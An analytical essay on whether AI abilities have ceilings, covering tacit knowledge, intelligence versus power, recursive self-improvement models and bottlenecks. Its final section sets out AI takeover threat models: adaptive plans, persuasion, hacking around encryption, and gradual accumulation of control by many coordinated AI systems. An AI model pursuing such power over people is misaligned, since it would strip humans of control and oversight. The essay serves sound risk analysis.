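His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss makes the mirrors this smooth, including its own employees. The knowledge consists of many small techniques spread among employees, some of whom don't realise they are using them. He thinks this is why other countries have been unable to steal it.

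A company trying to catch up could put sensors throughout its factory and record everything its workers do. AI could then combine the recordings and suggest small changes to test. An experienced engineer might have been able to make any one of these suggestions, but no engineer could watch the whole factory at once. Smith imagines companies improving their processes five times as fast as today, but he gives no evidence for that number. By the same bottleneck calculation as before, if half the time needed to test a change goes into running it on the production line, even instant analysis only doubles the pace.

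Copying also removes the need to train each new expert. Gwern notes that a Go world champion is selected from millions of children and needs at least 15 years of training, while anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero to another computer. A country that needs ten times as many good engineers has to wait decades for them, but if AI could do the work, it would need ten times as many computers instead.

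Adding copies of a mind helps least when a problem requires more ability than any of the copies has. In Grace's example, a thousand mathematicians who can each solve problems up to difficulty 9 may be unable to solve a problem of difficulty 10. The first AI that could solve it would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would surpass all of humanity on that problem.

### Intelligence and power

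Being better at thinking doesn't automatically bring control over other people. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects to the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many areas, which he says would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

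Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to make many people cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. AI companies train their systems for economically valuable work such as programming, which has little to do with gaining that kind of authority.

Patel argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites research that intelligence test scores correlate only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with prosperity among nations. That comparison can mislead, because rich countries have better schools and health care, which raise test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete other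 firms in ordinary ways, and that we should not picture one AI outthinking everyone.

Grace makes a similar point by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average modern American. Bob has far more power over the world because he lives in a society that has accumulated knowledge and can coordinate millions of people. She doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could match what a society does. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help.

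These are good arguments against the idea that a single system slightly above human level could quickly take over, but they are much weaker against large numbers of AI systems. A reader of Patel's essay replied that thousands of copies with shared goals would themselves be a group that could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people. Grace agrees that AI systems may be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating.

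What AI systems can do with those abilities depends partly on what people let them do. Grace points out that the systems may have no property, wages or legal rights, and that people have reason to distrust them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish abilities from power, and would concentrate on preventing AI systems from acquiring power, whatever their abilities. This is sensible, but firms may give AI more authority because it works better without waiting for human approval. If AI speeds up every step of a project except approval, approval soon takes up most of the project's time.

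### AI that improves AI

If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, a small advantage could grow. No known ceiling on AI research would prevent this. Hardware is still far from its physical limits. Nobody has calculated the minimum computing power that a given level of ability requires, so we can't say how much better the software could become.

Barak and Edelman argue that such limits still exist. The performance of today's systems improves predictably with data and computing power, so a system that could only rewrite its own code might soon reach the best performance its hardware allows. It would then need more hardware to improve further. Gwern replies to this kind of argument that improvement doesn't have to continue forever to have large consequences, as long as it stops well above human ability.

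How fast AI would improve is a separate question. Grace warns that a feedback loop need not cause an explosion, since technology has long helped to improve technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Two of the nine economists who wrote it explain in a note published by METR (2026) that METR wants to know whether to expect progress to accelerate.

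In a simple model, AI does all the research, so doubling its productivity doubles the research done each month. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of productivity takes more research than the last.

- If the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research, it takes only 70 percent as long, because twice as much research gets done each month. Progress accelerates.
- If it takes twice as much research, each doubling takes as long as the last.
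- If it takes four times as much, each doubling takes twice as long. Progress slows, but if the first doubling takes one year, AI is still 16 times as productive after 15 years.

Computer chips show how much harder ideas can become to find. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI research could increase its own workforce, but it's unclear whether the increase would be large enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

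Experiments could also become a bottleneck. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. In their main analysis, extra researchers could. But when Whitfill and Wu accounted for experiments growing along with the leading models, researchers and computing power had to increase together. In that case, a shortage of computing power for experiments would soon hold back millions of AI researchers.

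Amodei's statement that AI already substantially speeds up Anthropic's work is evidence that the feedback exists, but not that it is strong enough to make progress accelerate. Companies have also been buying more chips, which would speed up progress even without the feedback. A better test would be to hold computing power fixed and measure whether each doubling in software efficiency takes less time than the one before.

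### Which arguments about catastrophe lose force

Some people fear that AI systems could take control of the world from humanity, and their arguments rely on several abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and the ability to improve AI. These abilities have different limits, so evidence that one is tightly limited gives little reason to think the others are.

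| Ability | Main limit | Room above people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a society years ahead | Missing data and growing errors | Probably small for detailed forecasts |
| Persuading individuals | People's attention and resistance | Substantial in short text chats, unknown for harmful requests |
| Writing and attacking software | Computation, for strong ciphers | Probably large outside ciphers |
| Engineering physical technology | Time and materials for building and testing | Possibly large in design, smaller in total time |

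Limits on single tasks most weaken the arguments that depend on long-range social prediction. An AI probably couldn't predict how governments and markets would react to each step of a secret ten-year plan. Long plans also tend to fail. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 90 percent chance, the plan succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If many AIs tried separately, one would probably succeed eventually, but the early failures would warn people.

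An AI that can revise its plan needs much less foresight. It could watch how people respond and adjust its plan, much as the computers in an unstable aircraft keep correcting its flight. It would need up-to-date information and a way to act, and people could restrict both.

AI has out-persuaded the best human persuaders in short conversations, so people are not at the ceiling there. This weakens Barak and Edelman's earlier argument for being sceptical of social manipulation, which was that even a very intelligent adult has trouble getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. They could still be right about people who firmly refuse, and these experiments don't support the assumption that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

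Limits on computation do little to protect software, because attackers seldom need to break a strong cipher. Gwern cites documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which described how the NSA, an American intelligence agency, got around encryption by exploiting faulty programs, tampering with equipment and obtaining keys. Barak and Edelman expect AI to help defenders too, for example by proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. If both sides have similar AI, the result may depend on how quickly defenders can repair systems already in use.

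In physical engineering, limits on single tasks weaken claims that an AI could invent and build a decisive new technology within days, because it would have to make things and test whether they work. Scenarios where an AI uses known technologies remain possible because these need far fewer experiments. So do scenarios where it works for years, since it could run many tests at once.

Low ceilings matter least to the argument that AI systems could gain control gradually, by doing more and more of the world's work. This could happen without a brilliant plan or a single mind far above the human level. Grace thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. She writes that they probably couldn't take over the world if their combined ability were slightly greater than von Neumann's, but probably could if it equalled that of a million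 human civilisations.
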